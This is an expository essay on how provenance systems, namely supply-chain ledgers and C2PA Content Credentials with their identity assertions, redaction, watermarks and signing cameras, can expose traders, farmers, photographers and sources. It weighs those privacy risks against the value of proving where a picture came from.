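If a coffee exporter records every sack on a ledger shared with competitors, those competitors could see which cooperatives it buys from and how much each one delivers, then offer the cooperatives a better price. The same risk at first kept container carriers off TradeLens.

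Hiding the entries' contents solves only part of this problem. If the exporter adds 900 entries in March and 400 in April, a competitor who can't read any of them still learns that its business has probably fallen by more than half. Hyperledger Fabric, the software behind Food Trust, can send private details to selected members only, but the other members of the channel still get a hash of each entry. TradeLens gave its carriers separate channels, but this left fewer independent parties to check each one, and independent checking was the main reason for having a ledger.

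Drug companies have tried using cryptography to keep their trades private. In the MediLedger pilot, 25 companies, including Pfizer and Walmart, tested a ledger for tracing prescription drugs in the US. Sellers proved that they owned a package with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The ledger's computers could check the proof without learning who was selling what to whom. In its final report, in February 2020, the group judged that this met the industry's need for privacy. Even so, most American drug companies have since dealt with the tracing law by sending files directly to their trading partners, which keeps the data from everyone else without such proofs.

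### Who did the recording

A large buyer could also pass the work to its suppliers. In September 2018, Walmart gave its leafy greens suppliers a year to put records tracing their produce back to the farm on Food Trust. Walmart would get faster recalls, while growers and packers had to make time for labeling and uploading.

The British company Provenance ran a tuna pilot in Indonesia in the first half of 2016. Fishers registered their catch by text message, a sensible choice because it works on cheap phones. Each message created a blockchain entry that moved along the supply chain with the fish. Provenance's published aims were to prove that the fish met standards at the source, stop sellers from using one certificate twice, and explore an open tracing system for shoppers, but they didn't include a better price for the fishers.

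Even when shoppers pay more for a traced product, the brand and the shop decide how much of the extra money reaches the person who made the first entry. The record may also weaken that person's bargaining position, because a buyer who can see a farmer's whole harvest knows how much is unsold in a bad month and can offer less for it. The farmer usually can't see what the buyer pays others.

### How names left the standard and came back

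This exposure is more serious for photographers, because a record of who took a picture can put them in danger. The fullest early account of the problem is Kaye and Dixon's September 2025 review for the World Privacy Forum, an American research nonprofit. They read C2PA's specifications and developers' public discussions, and interviewed people who had built or tested the tools. Their evidence therefore covers what the system allows, not how often anyone has been harmed.

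Early versions of the standard included assertions about "identified humans". Version 2.0 removed them in January 2024, partly to protect creators who might be at risk, and its drafters called this a "philosophical change". A month later, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) formed, in part to write a specification for naming people and organizations. C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* now refers readers to CAWG's specifications for adding names. It gives news as an example of a field where the person or organization behind the content is often critically important to the audience.

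An organization signs its identity assertion with its own certificate. An individual can instead go through an identity claims aggregator, a company that collects proof of who somebody is:

1. The photographer shows the aggregator that they control certain accounts or documents, such as a social media profile, a press association's credential or a driver's license.
2. The aggregator verifies each one and may store the result.
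3. When the photographer exports a picture, the aggregator signs a statement for that particular file, listing the verified identities and when it checked them.
4. The editing program puts the statement into the manifest.

Tying the statement to one file prevents an attacker from copying it onto another picture, which CAWG warns could have severe consequences for the victim if that picture is illegal. But this arrangement also lets the aggregator know a person's accounts, perhaps their legal name, and which files they have signed.

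C2PA's guidance requires products to tell users what they collect and to get their clear consent first, but Kaye and Dixon point out that C2PA can't make implementers follow its privacy advice. C2PA's own assessment of possible harms also acknowledges this. It describes governments that issue digital certificates to all citizens and then use them to persecute journalists, and software that sells creators' information to third parties.

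### Redaction on paper and in software

A newsroom that wants to keep part of a manifest and hide the rest can use redaction, which removes an assertion without breaking the signature. This works because the signature covers a list of hashes and not the assertions themselves. Suppose a camera has recorded the exact location of a source's house. The picture desk could remove it as follows:

1. It deletes the assertion that contains the location and leaves its hash in the signed claim.
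2. It adds an update manifest, which declares that someone has removed this assertion.
3. If the deleted assertion also held harmless details, such as the camera model, it puts those into a new assertion.

A validator then finds the old signature intact and accepts the gap because the newer manifest declares it.

The remaining hash could reveal the location, just as a plain hash of a farmer's name on a ledger can reveal the name. A town five kilometers across contains about 250,000 ten-meter squares. An attacker who knows or can guess the rest of the assertion could hash every one on a laptop in about a second and find the match. The standard lets programs prevent this by adding random data to the assertion.

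According to Kaye and Dixon, nobody can redact the record of actions such as crops and deletions, because C2PA considers it essential to a file's history. The name of a removed assertion normally remains as well, so a reader can tell, for example, that the file once included a location. C2PA also warns that redacted information "may still be accessible", as it would be in any copy saved before the redaction.

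Blurring a face takes extra care because the editing program may store a small preview of the picture from before the edit. Readers can use this preview to spot a deceptive change, but the police could also use it to recognize a witness.

Many newsrooms can't redact at all because, IPTC reports, the feature is not yet well implemented across all tools. Kaye and Dixon describe a large content delivery network whose customers can only preserve all existing credentials or discard them all. C2PA's implementation guidance also mentions encrypting an assertion so that only people with the key can read it. A court could then see the location while the public couldn't, but the newsroom would have one more key to protect.

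### The filmmaker's clip

WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* describes seven scenarios in which credentials could harm people. The human rights group launched it in Geneva in July 2026, after about thirty experts reviewed it. Masnick (2026) quotes one scenario at length in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*.

A documentary filmmaker uses editing software that supports C2PA because her foreign distributors require it. During setup she enters her name, email address and country. By default, the software uses a CAWG identity assertion to attach her account details to every file she exports. The option to turn this off is in an advanced settings panel she has never opened, and its wording assumes she knows the specifications.

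For most of the year this does no harm. Then she happens to film a confrontation between managers and workers who are organizing without official recognition. She decides to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom organization abroad. She hasn't used AI at any point, but she exports the clip as usual, with her name in the file.

The filmmaker is WITNESS's hypothetical example, and software that behaved like hers would at least go against the spirit of C2PA's guidance on consent. But a bad default setting and a user in a hurry would be enough to cause the same problem, even without a hacker or hostile government. C2PA could make this less likely by refusing to approve software that adds a name without the user asking for it.

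Governments could also deliberately use the system against people. WITNESS points out that a state could require journalists to register their identity with a national authority before their work may carry verified credentials, without any change to the specifications. From the outside, such a rule would look like a legitimate use of identity assertions. Marks & Clerk's *When AI transparency tools might endanger human rights* mentions two other stories from the report, one in which credentials help to trace a content creator who criticizes a government, and another in which officials keep someone out of verification work because of their views.

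### Many files, one person

A photographer who never adds a name may still be identifiable. WITNESS describes a state that scrapes an online store of manifests and maps an activist photographer's movements over months of published work. None of the files is sensitive by itself, but together the locations, times and device details in them form a profile.

Research on other data supports this. In 2013, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied the phone records of 1.5 million people and found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of them. Signing can make people even easier to identify. If a camera uses the same certificate for 200 pictures and its owner publishes one of them with a byline, anyone who has the files can attribute the other 199 to the owner.

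Google's Pixel 10 avoids this by using a new certificate for every picture, and Google says even it can't link the pictures to one another or to their owner. Other manufacturers could do the same, but they would have to issue and manage many more certificates.

When platforms process a photo, they usually strip its location along with its manifest, which has protected some photographers by accident. Repositories, recovery watermarks and the new rules against stripping are meant to preserve provenance, but they will also preserve private details unless someone removes them first. People who view the "cr" label would hardly notice, since it shows only a few facts, but Kaye and Dixon stress that any system handling the file can read the whole manifest, which may include coordinates, altitude and the depth of each point in the scene.

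Readers also leave traces when their software checks a certificate online or searches for a lost manifest. The search sends a fingerprint or watermark number to whoever runs the database. WITNESS warns that this can create a record of what people check without their knowledge.

### What a watermark reveals

An AI watermark reveals that somebody used AI, which matters most in text people send under their own names. Masnick objects that a label reading only "some AI was used" doesn't distinguish people writing in a second language, or disabled people who rely on AI tools, from people with bad motives.

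A watermark can also identify the user if the developer encodes that information in it. A unique number for everyone on Earth takes only 33 bits, and the image watermark in Nemecek and colleagues' experiment holds 256. In 2005, the Electronic Frontier Foundation decoded the faint yellow dots that a Xerox color printer added to its pages and found the date, the time and the printer's serial number. Similar dots appeared on a secret American document that The Intercept published in 2017. They probably weren't decisive in identifying the leaker, since investigators started from a list of the six people who had printed the document, according to the FBI's affidavit.

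There seems to be no published evidence that the watermarks of Google, OpenAI or Anthropic contain a user's identity. But outsiders can't easily rule it out, because companies keep their detection keys or decoders private. A company that stores its outputs by account could also search its own records to find the user without any watermark. China's labeling rules make that search easier, because the hidden metadata they require includes a number for the content as well as the provider's name. In January, WITNESS (2026) said the EU's marking rules should limit user data to what is strictly necessary and avoid exposing or centralizing it.

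The more practical risk comes from watermarks that lead back to a manifest. Masnick's headline blames watermark rules, but the filmmaker's name is in the manifest, and she could remove it by deleting the manifest from the clip. If her software had also added a recovery watermark and stored a copy of the manifest online, deleting the manifest from the clip wouldn't have been enough, because anyone with a suitable validator could have used the watermark to find the copy.

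### When the publisher signs for everyone

Until redaction tools improve, IPTC recommends "clean slate stamping". Before publishing a picture, a newsroom deletes every existing manifest and signs a new one that contains its own identity assertion and only the information it is willing to vouch for. If a resident sends the Ashford Courier a phone video of the flood and asks to stay anonymous, the published manifest identifies only the Courier.

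This protects sources with tools that newsrooms can already buy, and it seems the right advice for now. It also gives up much of what Content Credentials were meant to offer. A reader can check that the Courier published the video and that nobody has changed it since, but can't trace it back to a camera. A picture from a staff photographer's signing camera and one that a stranger emailed may end up with much the same manifest. If a fake fools the editor, the newspaper's signature makes it more convincing. The secure chips and sensor keys help the newsroom check what it receives, but the public has to rely on the newsroom, much as the identity wallets ended up relying on registrars and city offices. That may be enough for a well-known broadcaster, but it does less for a new outlet that hoped a camera's signature would make up for its lack of a reputation.

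The newsroom can keep the original file and show it to a court or another newsroom if somebody disputes the picture, but a hostile court can also demand that file. Paquin considers an agency that wants to confirm that a picture came from one of its photographers without being able to tell which one, so that nobody can force it to name them. Some signature schemes allow this. Each member of a group signs with a different private key, and a check shows only that some member signed. But when nobody can identify the signer, the agency also can't easily tell whose key a thief is using.

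A Pixel 10 can show, without naming its owner, that a real camera took a picture, but no certificate can show that an anonymous witness is honest. The consultant Paul Reinitz, quoted by IPTC, says, "You can't have both complete anonymity and verified authenticity." He is right about the source, but his claim is too strong if authenticity means that a real camera took the picture.

The clean slate also comes too late for the filmmaker. The press freedom organization could remove her name before publishing the clip, but her name would already be in its inbox.

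### People without a camera, a certificate or a connection

A photographer can avoid all these risks by not using credentials, and doing so has little downside at present because few real pictures have them. Once readers expect credentials, they will be less inclined to believe a photographer who leaves them out.

The suspicion would fall mostly on bystanders. If 90% of news agencies' real pictures had credentials but only 5% of bystanders' did, a reader who doubted every picture without credentials would wrongly doubt bystanders' real pictures almost ten times as often as the agencies'.

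Equipment is the most obvious barrier. Goedecke notes that the Pixel 10 was the only phone that signed photos by default, and most signing cameras cost thousands of dollars. Pennington (2025) reports that manufacturers can't update cameras already in use as easily as phones, so photographers with older models may have to buy new ones. Kaye and Dixon found that one camera maker planned to offer its signing feature only to selected media outlets, which would leave out even a freelancer with the same camera.

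Even a national institution may need a lot of help to adopt credentials. Ukraine's public broadcaster, Suspilne, began testing them on its photos with a BBC Media Action grant that paid for two cameras and for services to transfer and process the pictures. The certificate company SSL.com supplied the certificates for free, BBC R&D started and supported the project, and a mentor from the Content Authenticity Initiative's community helped with the engineering. This model is encouraging, but a town newspaper or a village activist is unlikely to attract so many sponsors. BBC Media Action had held a session in 2025 on including outlets from poorer countries, with speakers from Suspilne and The Chanzo, a Tanzanian news organization.

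A witness without an internet connection may have to wait for a trusted time stamp, and governments often cut off the internet during the events that people most need to document. A picture can also have a valid signature from an authority that the checking tool doesn't recognize. Kaye and Dixon cite a researcher who used credentials on an election observation mission and thought the resulting warnings of "unknown" origin would confuse people and make them distrust the pictures.

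C2PA's *Initial Adoption Assessment* lists the risk that a market for signed journalism could disproportionately exclude marginalized communities and non-mainstream media, who may lack the tools or be unable to use them consistently for privacy reasons. The people most at risk from a provenance record may therefore also earn less for their pictures if they leave it out.

Better privacy technology doesn't solve this. *Semantic Non-Assembly* (2026) proposes a registry that holds only picture hashes and rounded times, and no part of the system keeps the photographer's identity. It concedes that pictures from unregistered manufacturers' devices would go unverified, which would put them at a disadvantage in legal settings.

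### When proof is worth the exposure

Some people badly need a provenance record. *Det er ikke mulig å bevise hvor bildet mitt kommer fra* (Arnesen, 2025) reports that the Norwegian photojournalist Nora Savosnick, frustrated that she couldn't prove where her pictures came from, spent her free time building a C2PA tool for newsrooms and photographers with the developer Corey Tegeler. Kodera argues that, because AI has become realistic, the main purpose of credentials is now to sign what is real instead of catching what is fake. According to WITNESS's *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026), people now routinely dismiss real footage of atrocities as fake, and this denial has become a dominant threat in the conflicts the group documents.

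That explains why WITNESS supports provenance rules despite its own report. In August, WITNESS (2026) wrote to a California senator to back SB 1000, a bill on AI transparency, if legislators amended it.

A court case in the Democratic Republic of Congo shows that a protected record can work. In 2018 a military court convicted two militia commanders of crimes against humanity after seeing photographs that investigators had taken with eyeWitness to Atrocities, an app from an International Bar Association project. The app records the time and place, detects later changes and sends the file to a secure store, and users don't have to give their names. The details went to lawyers and judges, who had a reason to see them, and were not included in a public file. This approach suits evidence better than news, because news readers have no judge to examine the file for them.

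Exposing a photographer is also harder to undo than doubt about a true picture. Someone who doubts a true picture may change their mind when other pictures of the same event appear, and the readers in The New York Times's study found several pictures more persuasive than the history of a single picture. But a photographer whom the police have identified can't become anonymous again. That is a strong reason for cameras and editing programs to leave out names and exact locations unless the user adds them to a particular file, even if some honest pictures then look less convincing.
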